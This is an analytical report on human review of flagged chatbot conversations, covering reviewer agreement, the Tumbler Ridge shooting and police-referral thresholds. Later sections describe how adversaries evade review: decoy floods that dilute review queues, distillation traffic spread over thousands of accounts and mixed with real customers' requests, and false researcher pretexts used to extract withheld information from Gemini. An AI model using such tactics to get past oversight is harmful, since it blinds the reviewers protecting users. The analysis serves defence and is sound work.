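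Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In the programming study, many of the remaining differences arose because someone had overlooked a brief warning inside a long reply. Training, feedback and more time per case can reduce such errors. A company can estimate how common they are by giving a reviewer the same case again some weeks later. If the verdict changes but the rules haven't, the change is hard to attribute to values or policy.

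Other reviewers read carefully but answer the wrong question. Several DICES raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the AI's reply. Clearer instructions should fix this. The distinction matters for misuse review because malicious requests often receive safe answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one annotator's verdicts on whole exchanges matched the existing labels on the prompts only 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. If a user asks for a weapon design and gets a refusal, two reviewers could disagree because one judges the attempt and the other judges the outcome.

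Careful reviewers can disagree when the rules are vague. Some DICES raters thought it unsafe for an AI to change the subject instead of correcting a harmful statement, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both acceptable, but the policy wasn't clear on either. Training can't resolve these disagreements until someone writes a clear rule.

Missing context is harder to fix. One of the psychiatrists pointed out that the raters didn't know how isolated a user was, whom the user might consult or what the user would do next, all of which affected the risk. Reviewers with the same rules and excerpt may fill such gaps differently. Seeing more of the conversation or the account's history could help, but training can't supply the missing facts. A company can tell reviewers what to assume when they don't know, for example that a question about poisons is for a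 novel. This would make their verdicts more consistent even when the assumption is false.

Finally, people who understand a case equally well can still disagree because their values differ. In DICES, millennials were more likely than older raters to consider it unsafe when an AI responded warmly to a user who claimed the Earth was flat and then changed the subject. But a reviewer's background predicts individual verdicts poorly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the researchers also considered combinations of traits. Participants who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings.

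Training can get reviewers to apply the company's standard even if they would have chosen another. The disagreement about values is then among the people who write the rules, and kappa no longer reflects it. Staff can also still disagree about values when the rules don't settle a case, as OpenAI staff did before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

These causes are hard to separate in practice. The DICES paper acknowledges that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed tasks. Jafari and colleagues attribute the psychiatrists' disagreement to incompatible clinical philosophies that better measurement can't resolve. But a written rule about AI disclaimers might have removed much of the psychiatrists' largest disagreement, whatever each of them thought of the rule.

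### What a second reviewer adds

Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because both reviewers may have made the same mistake. The readers' verdicts in the English screening data can be checked, since doctors later learned which women had cancer. Among 1,279 women whose cancer was found at their first screening or between then and the next one, the two readers agreed 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. But for 461 of these women (36%), both readers had seen no reason for further tests. Some of the cancers may not have been visible yet.

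How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. In the best case, their mistakes are independent. If each misses 20% of misuse, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so a company that acts when either finds misuse catches 96%. But it also acts on more harmless cases. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of them, at least one flags 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. A company that acts only when both find misuse catches 0.8² = 64% of misuse and wrongly acts on 0.05² = 0.25% of harmless cases.

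For the hypothetical service's 1,009,000 flagged messages a day, 9,000 of them real misuse, the different rules would have these results:

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misuse caught | Harmless messages acted on | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 5% | 7,200 | 50,000 | 1.01 million |
| Act if either finds misuse | 96% | 9.75% | 8,640 | 97,500 | 2.02 million |
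| Act only if both find misuse | 64% | 0.25% | 5,760 | 2,500 | 2.02 million |
| Third reviewer decides disagreements | 89.6% | 0.7% | 8,064 | 7,250 | 2.12 million |

Two reviewers therefore can't improve both error rates under either simple rule. Adding a third to settle disagreements can improve both, and it takes little extra work because the first two disagree on only about 10% of messages. Datasets often use the majority verdict of three reviewers for this reason. In *MetaHarm* (2025), for example, three crowd workers classified each YouTube video, and the majority verdict became the label.

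A company that only wants to confirm penalties can avoid doubling the work. The second reviewer can read just the 57,200 messages in which the first found misuse, which adds about 6% to the number of messages read. This catches none of the misuse that the first reviewer missed, and a second reviewer who knows about the first one's finding may be inclined to agree with it. To catch the missed cases, the second reviewer has to read the roughly 950,000 messages that the first dismissed, nearly all of which are harmless.

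A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same things. If a tenth of misuse is in slang that neither understands, and each catches 80% overall, the two together catch at most about 89%, even if they err independently on everything else. Among the 1,279 women with cancer, the second reader raised the share of cancers that at least one reader noticed from 58% to 64%. If the readers' errors had been independent, the share would have reached 83%.

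*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, another study of breast screening, found a somewhat larger benefit. A second radiologist read mammograms from 99,013 women without seeing the first radiologist's verdict. Cancers detected rose from 616 to 698, and false alarms rose from 2,312 to 2,842. Each additional cancer detected took about 1,200 extra readings and came with six or seven extra false alarms. A second review with these results may be worthwhile for detecting cancer or a planned attack, but probably not for detecting spam.

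The choice of second reader matters too. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, pairs of radiologists who discussed their differences detected 68.6% of cancers, compared with 63.9% for a single radiologist. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader noticed.

Chatbot reviewers may share more blind spots than these radiologists do, especially if they see the same short excerpt or the same highlighted words. English screening guidelines recommend pairing experienced readers with inexperienced ones, and readers who recall many women with those who recall few, although busy clinics find this hard to arrange. A company could similarly pair reviewers who know different languages or kinds of misuse. Such a pair might catch more misuse than two similar reviewers but have a lower kappa, so a company that rewarded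 teams for agreement could discourage the differences that make a second reading useful.

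## When a reviewer's concern leads to action

When a reviewer recognises a real threat, the company still has to act on it to prevent harm. Closing the account may be enough to disrupt a fraud. But someone who plans to shoot people can do it without a chatbot, so the company also has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI made that decision in June 2025, about eight months before one of the worst school shootings in Canada's history.

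### The Tumbler Ridge case

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that month. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected the account and that people then reviewed it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

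According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI at the time referred users to the police only if a case posed an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said it had considered referring the shooter but had found no credible or imminent planning.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The usual death toll of eight excludes Van Rootselaar, who also killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack.

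Less is certain about what happened inside OpenAI in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the messages, that some urged senior managers to contact the police, and that management decided against it. British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested that allegation, and O'Leary's letter mentions neither a debate nor who made the decision.

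By any of these accounts, the early steps of the process worked. A classifier flagged the user, and reviewers considered the messages serious enough for a ban. A better classifier or a larger review team wouldn't have changed the decision not to call the police.

The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but OpenAI discovered this account only after her name became public. In December 2026, OpenAI told a US court that ChatGPT had given her more than 1,800 refusals and had urged her over 500 times to seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI offered these numbers in its defence, but so many refusals also look like repeated warning signs. The totals don't show how many of the refusals led to a flag or came from the second account.

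More of the conversations are about to become public. On 3 December a federal judge refused to keep them entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, though the complete logs remain under seal for now. The conversations can show what the user wrote, but probably not how reviewers reasoned about it. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that the company was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents related to the shooting.

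### Judging the decision without hindsight

Unlike anyone reading those messages now, the reviewers didn't know what the user would do later, and they presumably also saw many violent conversations from people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar accounts it banned around that time, so outsiders can't tell how unusual this one looked.

The reviewers may even have applied the standard correctly. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, and nobody has shown that Van Rootselaar was already planning it in June. A standard that requires imminent danger will exclude people who are dangerous but have not decided when to act.

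It is also uncertain what the police would have done. British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the killings. That is possible, especially if officers had looked into Van Rootselaar's access to guns. But Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental health contacts with police, according to the Associated Press, and these did not prevent the attack.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but argues that people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. This seems fair to the individual reviewers, but it is less convincing as a defence of the company, because OpenAI wrote those processes and could have chosen a different threshold.

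Under criteria OpenAI has since adopted, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer the case. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence.

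The promise to refer the same account today is weak evidence that the new rules work, because the people who made it knew about the shooting. A fairer test would give reviewers conversations from past attackers, mixed with similar ones from people who harmed nobody, and count how many of each they referred. The Tumbler Ridge messages are probably too well known to use in this test.

The date of the change matters too, because if OpenAI had adopted the looser standard before the attack, it could have found the banned account by applying the standard to old cases. O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, after OpenAI had failed to answer similar questions the day before.

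In March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon later said OpenAI would do this, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Rechecking every flag could take an enormous amount of work. A company could start with the accounts it had banned for violence, which are fewer and more likely to matter.

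### Referrals that led to arrests

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed her hobbies and the places she often went, and described waiting for her in a gym car park, shooting her if she rejected him and then killing himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and reported him to the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the US site Futurism. He was arrested, pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

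This case is good evidence that a referral can reach the right police force in time to matter. But the man had named a victim, a place, a weapon and a deadline, so the old standard would very likely have covered him too, and the case doesn't support the looser one. The guilty plea also doesn't prove that he would have killed anyone, and his lawyer said he owned no guns.

Anthropic has also referred a user to the police. A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed local police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary".

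A case from Brazil shows how much harm a wrongful referral could do. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

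The farmer may be guilty, and the arrest may have protected a child. But if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who can read the surrounding conversation. A violent sentence might answer a question from the chatbot or be part of a story the user and the chatbot were writing together. A company that refers someone to investigators should send the whole exchange wherever the law allows.

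These cases are also a biased sample, because the news covers arrests but probably not referrals where police find that the user was only writing a novel.

### How strict the threshold should be

A looser standard catches more real threats but also sends more harmless people to the police, and that second number can grow quickly. Suppose reviewers investigate 10,000 users who have written about violence, and 20 of them would attack someone. In every row of this table, reviewers are equally good at telling those 20 users from the rest, with a *d′* of about 2, and only the amount of evidence they require changes.

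| Standard for a referral | Future attackers referred (of 20) | Harmless users referred (of 9,980) | Share of referrals that are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 60 | 9.1% |
| Looser | 12 | 399 | 2.9% |
| Very loose | 18 | 2,395 | 0.7% |

Moving from the strict standard to the looser one catches six more attackers but also means referring 339 more harmless people to the police, or about 57 for each extra attacker. Catching the next six means referring another 1,996 harmless people, or about 333 for each. If the police stopped only half of the attackers referred to them, the number of harmless people referred for each extra attacker stopped would double in both cases.

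The numbers are invented, and "harmless" is a crude label. Some of the people in that column would have made criminal threats, and others would need help even though they would never attack anyone. But the steep rise is typical when real threats are rare and resemble conversations that are much more common. So someone can consistently support the first relaxation of a standard and oppose the second.

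A company can improve this tradeoff by giving reviewers more context or better expertise. With a *d′* of 2.5, reviewers could refer the same 399 harmless people and catch about 15 attackers instead of 12. OpenAI's use of mental health experts might help, but it could also add disagreement unless the experts work from specific shared criteria. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, for example, gave very different ratings.

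Geist's main objection to lower thresholds is that innocent users could face "police investigations or worse". He also doubts that such a rule would stay limited to chatbots. Technology companies also handle text messages, emails and stored documents, so the same standard could apply to almost everything people write. People who confide violent thoughts to a chatbot may also stop if they expect the police to find out. Some would lose a harmless outlet, and a few might lose their only encouragement to seek help.

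OpenAI replies that it limits what reviewers can access, binds them to confidentiality and assesses the most serious cases against structured criteria. These protections apply before a referral, and the user has much less protection afterwards. OpenAI accepts appeals against enforcement decisions such as bans, but its account of the process includes no appeal against a referral. Even if such an appeal succeeded, the police would already have read the material.

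Companies can also take steps between a ban and a call to the police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after several such endings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A mistaken alert to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken police visit, so a company can reasonably alert a parent on weaker evidence.

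Such an alert might have been relevant to Van Rootselaar, who had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, according to the judge's ruling, but OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls in June 2025. Even now, an alert reaches only parents who have linked their account. A user who loses access can also switch to another chatbot. OpenAI told the court that Van Rootselaar had written that she would use another AI model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

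### What OpenAI's referral figure leaves out

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day. It says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As support, it links to reports on the Brazilian arrest and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

The total number of referrals is a poor measure of how well the gate works. Suppose OpenAI announces 200 referrals. If 150 of them concerned real threats and OpenAI missed only 10 other real threats, the gate's precision would be 75% and its hit rate about 94%. If only 10 of them were real and OpenAI missed 90 others, those figures would be 5% and 10%.

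To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how many referrals turned out to be justified, how many threats OpenAI missed and how many cases it reviewed. The number of cases matters because 200 referrals from 400 investigations would suggest a very different standard from 200 out of 40,000. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Even if the total had doubled, the cause could be a looser standard, more users, better detection or more people planning violence.

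Some of these numbers are hard to obtain. When the police intervene and no attack follows, nobody can be sure there would have been one otherwise. The company could still ask police what they found in each case and report how many referrals led to charges, to mental health care or to nothing.

A company can also find some of the threats it missed. When the police name an attacker, it can search for that person's accounts and check whether a classifier flagged them and what the reviewers decided. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account through her name. Doing this for every publicly identified attacker would give a minimum count of missed threats, because it would leave out attackers who used false details or whose crimes never became known.

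OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report could supply some of this information. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI says the report will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to safety problems, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". As Rijo points out, it has not listed the metrics it will publish. It has not committed to counting referrals by country or saying how many accounts it banned, so even a report with many instructive examples could leave the gate's accuracy unknown.

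### Whether the police could handle more

Two referrals a day, spread over several countries, shouldn't overwhelm anyone. If each took an investigator 20 hours, which is only a guess, 200 referrals would occupy about eight full-time investigators for the quarter. But moving from the strict standard in the table to the very loose one multiplies referrals by almost 37. The same increase would raise OpenAI's referrals to about 7,300 a quarter, which would require about 280 investigators.

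The work would also arrive unevenly. Tumbler Ridge has 2,700 people and lies more than 1,000 kilometres from Vancouver. A small police detachment in a town like this could struggle to handle even a few urgent referrals at once. Each extra office a warning passes through, such as the FBI in the Florida and Brazilian cases, can add delay.

Like the company's reviewers, the police could suffer from the low-prevalence effect. At the very loose standard, only one referral in 134 would concern a real threat. Officers who had visited a hundred harmless people might examine the next one less carefully.

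A specialist body could sort the warnings before they reach the police. OpenAI's reports of child exploitation already go to a US clearing house instead of local police. Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess ChatGPT conversations flagged for threats of violence and decide whether to notify the police (Giansante, 2026, *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*). This would take the final decision away from a company with its reputation at stake, but it would also let more strangers read private conversations, including many the police would never have seen.

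### Legal duties to report

Giansante argues that Canada should stop leaving the decision to companies. Canadian law requires banks to report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have reporting duties when they believe a patient poses a serious threat. When she wrote in May 2026, AI companies had no comparable duty. She thinks companies that set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong will tend to do nothing.

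The Logic reported that after the shooting, Canadian ministers threatened to change the law if OpenAI didn't change its practices. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis intervention protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A protocol might consist of showing a helpline number, so the bill's effect on police referrals will depend on the detailed rules. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

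Courts could create a duty sooner. Victims, their families and British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That argument is in some tension with Altman's letter to the town, which said he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, though someone can regret a decision without having had a legal duty to decide otherwise. Even a therapist's duty might not cover violent scenarios that name no victim.

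A legal duty to report could also lead companies to report too many users. If the law punished them for every missed attacker but never for a wrongful referral, their safest policy would be to report almost everyone who alarmed a reviewer. This would burden the police and harmless users. Legislators could reduce that risk by defining the threshold for referral themselves and penalising careless referrals as well as careless failures to report.

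Geist would first have the law require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities each year. If those standards prove too strict, he would have the government develop a common one. This is slower than imposing a duty to report at once, and it would not by itself have led anyone to report the account in June 2025. But without such figures, legislators setting a threshold for reporting would be guessing how many harmless people would be reported to the police.

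## How adversaries exploit overloaded reviewers

People who want to misuse a chatbot can deliberately lengthen its review queue. One person with a script can send thousands of requests at almost no cost, but the company has to pay someone to read each one its classifiers flag. Ordinary users create the same imbalance by accident, but an adversary can choose when to add to the queue and by how much.

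### How decoys lower the chance of detection

Suppose a company's reviewers can read 10,000 flagged cases a day and recognise 80% of the misuse they read. They normally receive 8,000 cases a day and read them all, so they catch 80% of the flagged misuse. Then an attacker adds 32,000 harmless decoys a day that the classifier also flags. If the reviewers choose at random from the 40,000 cases, they read a quarter of them and catch, on average, 20% of the flagged misuse.

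With capacity *C*, ordinary flags *F*, decoys *D* and hit rate *h*, the chance of catching a given case once the queue exceeds capacity is

*h* × *C* / (*F* + *D*).

| Decoys added | Total flags | Share read | Chance of catching a given misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 12,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 32,000 | 40,000 | 25% | 20% |
| 72,000 | 80,000 | 12.5% | 10% |

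The first 2,000 decoys have no effect because the reviewers have time to spare. After that, to halve the chance that a given flag is read, the attacker has to double the total number of flags. At five minutes a case, the company would need 417 reviewers a day instead of 104 to read all 40,000 flags, for as long as the decoys kept coming.

The real drop could be larger, since decoys also make misuse rarer in the queue, and people miss a larger share of items when they are rare. But a fivefold rise in flags is hard to overlook and may lead the company to investigate who is causing it.

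A flood of decoys protects misusers if flagged users keep their access while their cases wait. It mostly hurts innocent users if the company suspends every flagged account until someone has read the case. One day of 32,000 decoys would leave 30,000 cases unread, and reviewers with room for only 2,000 extra cases a day would need 15 days to catch up.

### What AI companies have observed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the closest documented case to a flood of decoys. Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. Anthropic attributes three unauthorised campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reseller managed over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers'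 requests to make the distillation harder to detect.

Those other requests came from real customers, though, and Anthropic doesn't say anyone meant to overload its human reviewers. The case shows that adversaries hide misuse in a larger volume of traffic, but it is still an inference that they deliberately flood a chatbot company's reviewers.

The evidence that adversaries spread their activity over many accounts is much stronger. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a distillation campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba reached nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If each reviewer read 1,500 exchanges a shift, reading one day's traffic would take about 2,000 reviewers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool.

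OpenAI also encounters groups of accounts and returning users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed expert community. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports new activity by an influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operation was also trying to make videos with other companies' tools, so reviewers at any one company may see only part of what an adversary is doing.

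Spreading activity out can make each conversation look harmless. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary roleplay service, and no single exchange revealed the deception, so a reviewer could have read one of these conversations carefully and still dismissed it.

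### False pretexts and true ones

Some adversaries pose as someone with a legitimate reason for their request. Google observed people claiming to be cybersecurity researchers or students in a security competition to get information that its Gemini model would otherwise withhold. They were trying to deceive the model, but a reviewer who later read the conversation would see the same story. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) describes a different problem, in which fake lawyers used ChatGPT to deceive fraud victims.

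Adversaries also appear to use pretexts to get access from companies. Anthropic said that the fraudulent accounts most commonly came through its routes for education, security research and startups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. It did not say whether employees had approved any of those accounts, so this may not have been a failure of human review.

A professional explanation can also be true without establishing whether the work is misuse. Anthropic describes working scientists who used Claude for biological research that could help treat disease or make a weapon, and it does not claim that they intended harm. One grant application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was due to take place at a military institute, which was part of the reason Anthropic investigated further. A reviewer who saw only the scientific questions would have missed that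 affiliation.

In a few seconds, a user can claim to work at a hospital, but a reviewer might need an hour to confirm it. Reviewers let impostors through if they accept every plausible claim, and turn away real doctors and researchers if they reject the claims they have no time to check.

### False reports and tired reviewers

The best-known examples of mass false reporting come from social media. In December 2021, Facebook's owner, Meta, said it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed false reports against activists and other critics of the government. Such reports can get an innocent person banned and take up reviewers' time.

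Chatbots are less exposed to mass reporting because strangers can't normally see a private conversation and report it. The more likely targets are things users make public, such as shared conversations and custom chatbots. A company can limit the damage by treating all reports about the same item as one case and by not basing its decision on how many reports there are.

In 2022, an intruder got into Uber's systems by wearing down a contractor, who received repeated login requests and finally approved one. The contractor was protecting their own account, though, and wasn't a trained reviewer with a queue. The idea that attackers could deliberately exploit the fatigue of chatbot reviewers is an inference from cases like this and from the experiments on attention. Such an attack would also be hard to time, since outsiders usually can't see how long the queue is or how long a reviewer has been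 working.

### Reviewing related cases together

Software that groups near-duplicates can undo much of the harm a flood of decoys does to review. Suppose 30,000 of the 32,000 decoys fall into 300 groups of similar messages, and reviewers read five from each. They then have 11,500 cases to review: 1,500 group samples, 2,000 ungrouped decoys and the original 8,000 flags. They can read 87% of these, which brings the chance of catching an ungrouped case of misuse back up to about 70%.

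When reviewers judge cases in groups, a real case of misuse can end up among harmless ones and get the same verdict. Reviewers should therefore choose at random which cases in a group to read, and separately review any that differ in an important way. Grouping will also become less effective if adversaries use AI to vary their messages.

Repetition can be evidence of misuse. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks benign on its own. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, and this pattern revealed a distillation campaign. A reviewer reading the prompts one at a time would have spent far longer and probably learned less.

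Reviewing 5,000 accounts separately, at five minutes each, would take about 52 shifts, and the operator behind them could open new ones in the meantime. Anthropic instead tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation, so it can act against them all together. An investigation that took two people a week would use ten shifts.

But a mistake about a network can affect thousands of people. Resellers serve unrelated customers, and some may have done nothing worse than buy access from the wrong company. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Investigators therefore need to establish what a network's members have in common before treating them all as misusers.

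Banning a network may also stop it only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. Bans work better when accounts are hard to replace, which is one argument for checking identities.

### Quotas and costs

A quota limits how much review one person can use. If each person could send no more than ten flagged requests a day, sending 32,000 decoys in a day would take 3,200 people. But if the company applied the quota to accounts without checking who owned them, a network of 20,000 accounts could send that many with an average of fewer than two each.

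Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, examines how institutions could limit their review work without first judging what people submit. The paper concerns patent offices, courts and academic peer review, and its conclusions have to be adapted for AI services. It defines the work arriving at reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If that work grows by a fraction *g* each year and capacity stays fixed at *s* times the present amount, reviewers become overloaded after

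*t* = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If the workload grows 30% a year, a team with twice the capacity it needs today will be fully occupied in 2.6 years. Doubling the team again adds another 2.6 years, whereas halving the growth rate to 15% gives the original team about five years in total. Naito therefore argues that hiring alone can't keep up with compound growth unless the workforce grows just as fast.

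The proposed system has three parts. A score estimates how long a submission will take to review from things a computer can count, such as pages or references. A cap limits reviewers' hours in each period, and unfinished submissions wait for the next one. Anyone who exceeds a personal quota or submits something unusually demanding bears an additional cost for each such submission.

Naito wants people to spend their own verified time on submitting rather than pay a fee, because a fee large enough to deter a rich organisation would exclude many others. In one version, the submitter waits for two hours at an office that checks identity, or 16 hours if the submission's score is eight times the threshold. Naito describes this version only to show that such a system is possible, and doesn't recommend it.

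Even a short delay on each request would add up for an adversary sending a flood of decoys. At two hours each, 32,000 decoys would take 64,000 hours, about what 31 people work in a year. A one-minute delay, which is more realistic for a chatbot, would still add up to 533 hours if no one could wait on more than one request at a time. That delay would be a minor nuisance to someone who occasionally triggers a flag.

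The cost of waiting does little to stop a single valuable request. In Naito's example, a submission is worth 10,000 to its sender and scores twice the threshold, and the time of the person waiting costs 30 an hour. The sender would give up only if the basic waiting time exceeded 166 hours. An organisation planning a lucrative fraud might pay someone to wait.

### How much time a cap could buy

In Naito's simulations, the full system delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, from year five to year eight, and it lasted longer in 91% of 100,000 runs. Nobody has tried the system, so these results depend on Naito's assumptions, including that submissions would grow by 10% to 27% a year, that the time needed for each would grow by 10% to 40%, and that the score would initially remove 50% to 95% of the work.

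The result depends heavily on how long the score keeps working. Naito assumed that the score's effect would fade over 5 to 50 years as people learned to write submissions that scored lower. If it faded within about six years, the system beat hiring alone in fewer than half the runs. Naito acknowledges that people with AI tools might learn to evade the score in one or two years.

Quotas are the more durable part, provided that running them doesn't take money from reviewers. But people who can submit less often may put more into each submission. Chatbot users could likewise have longer conversations, so a company might receive fewer cases and still have as much to read.

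The model also assumes that a quota caps the total at twice its starting level. A per-person quota doesn't guarantee this, because every new user adds another allowance. Even with the full system, half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median run, so the company would still have to decide what to leave unread.

### The burden on legitimate heavy users

Quotas and delays also affect people who have good reasons to submit a lot. On an AI service, a security tester, a crime novelist or a researcher studying extremist propaganda could trigger many flags without doing anything wrong. Naito's score isn't designed to distinguish such people from misusers, since it measures only the reviewing time a submission is likely to need.

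Naito notes that waiting in person would be especially hard for people who have disabilities, live far from an office or live in poor countries, while wealthy organisations could hire others to wait. Naito proposes hardship waivers, a maximum delay and credits for people whose submissions took less time than predicted.

Identity checks would also deter some people who need anonymity, such as victims of abuse who want advice. Anthropic limits this problem by requiring verification when it detects signs of misuse, such as unauthorised resale. Most users then never have to identify themselves, but Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check, so an innocent person who can't complete it loses access.

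### arXiv's submission cap

arXiv, a repository where researchers share papers before peer review, has tried a quota. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet its standards. It received 40,363 papers in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then doubled again in two years. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

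The authors weren't attacking the moderators, and many had used AI for legitimate research, but their papers affected the queue much as a flood would. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

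arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. On 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improved its tools and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI.

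The quota applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different members submit. That might be harmless if the papers are good, but it shows why a per-person quota only weakly limits the total number of submissions.

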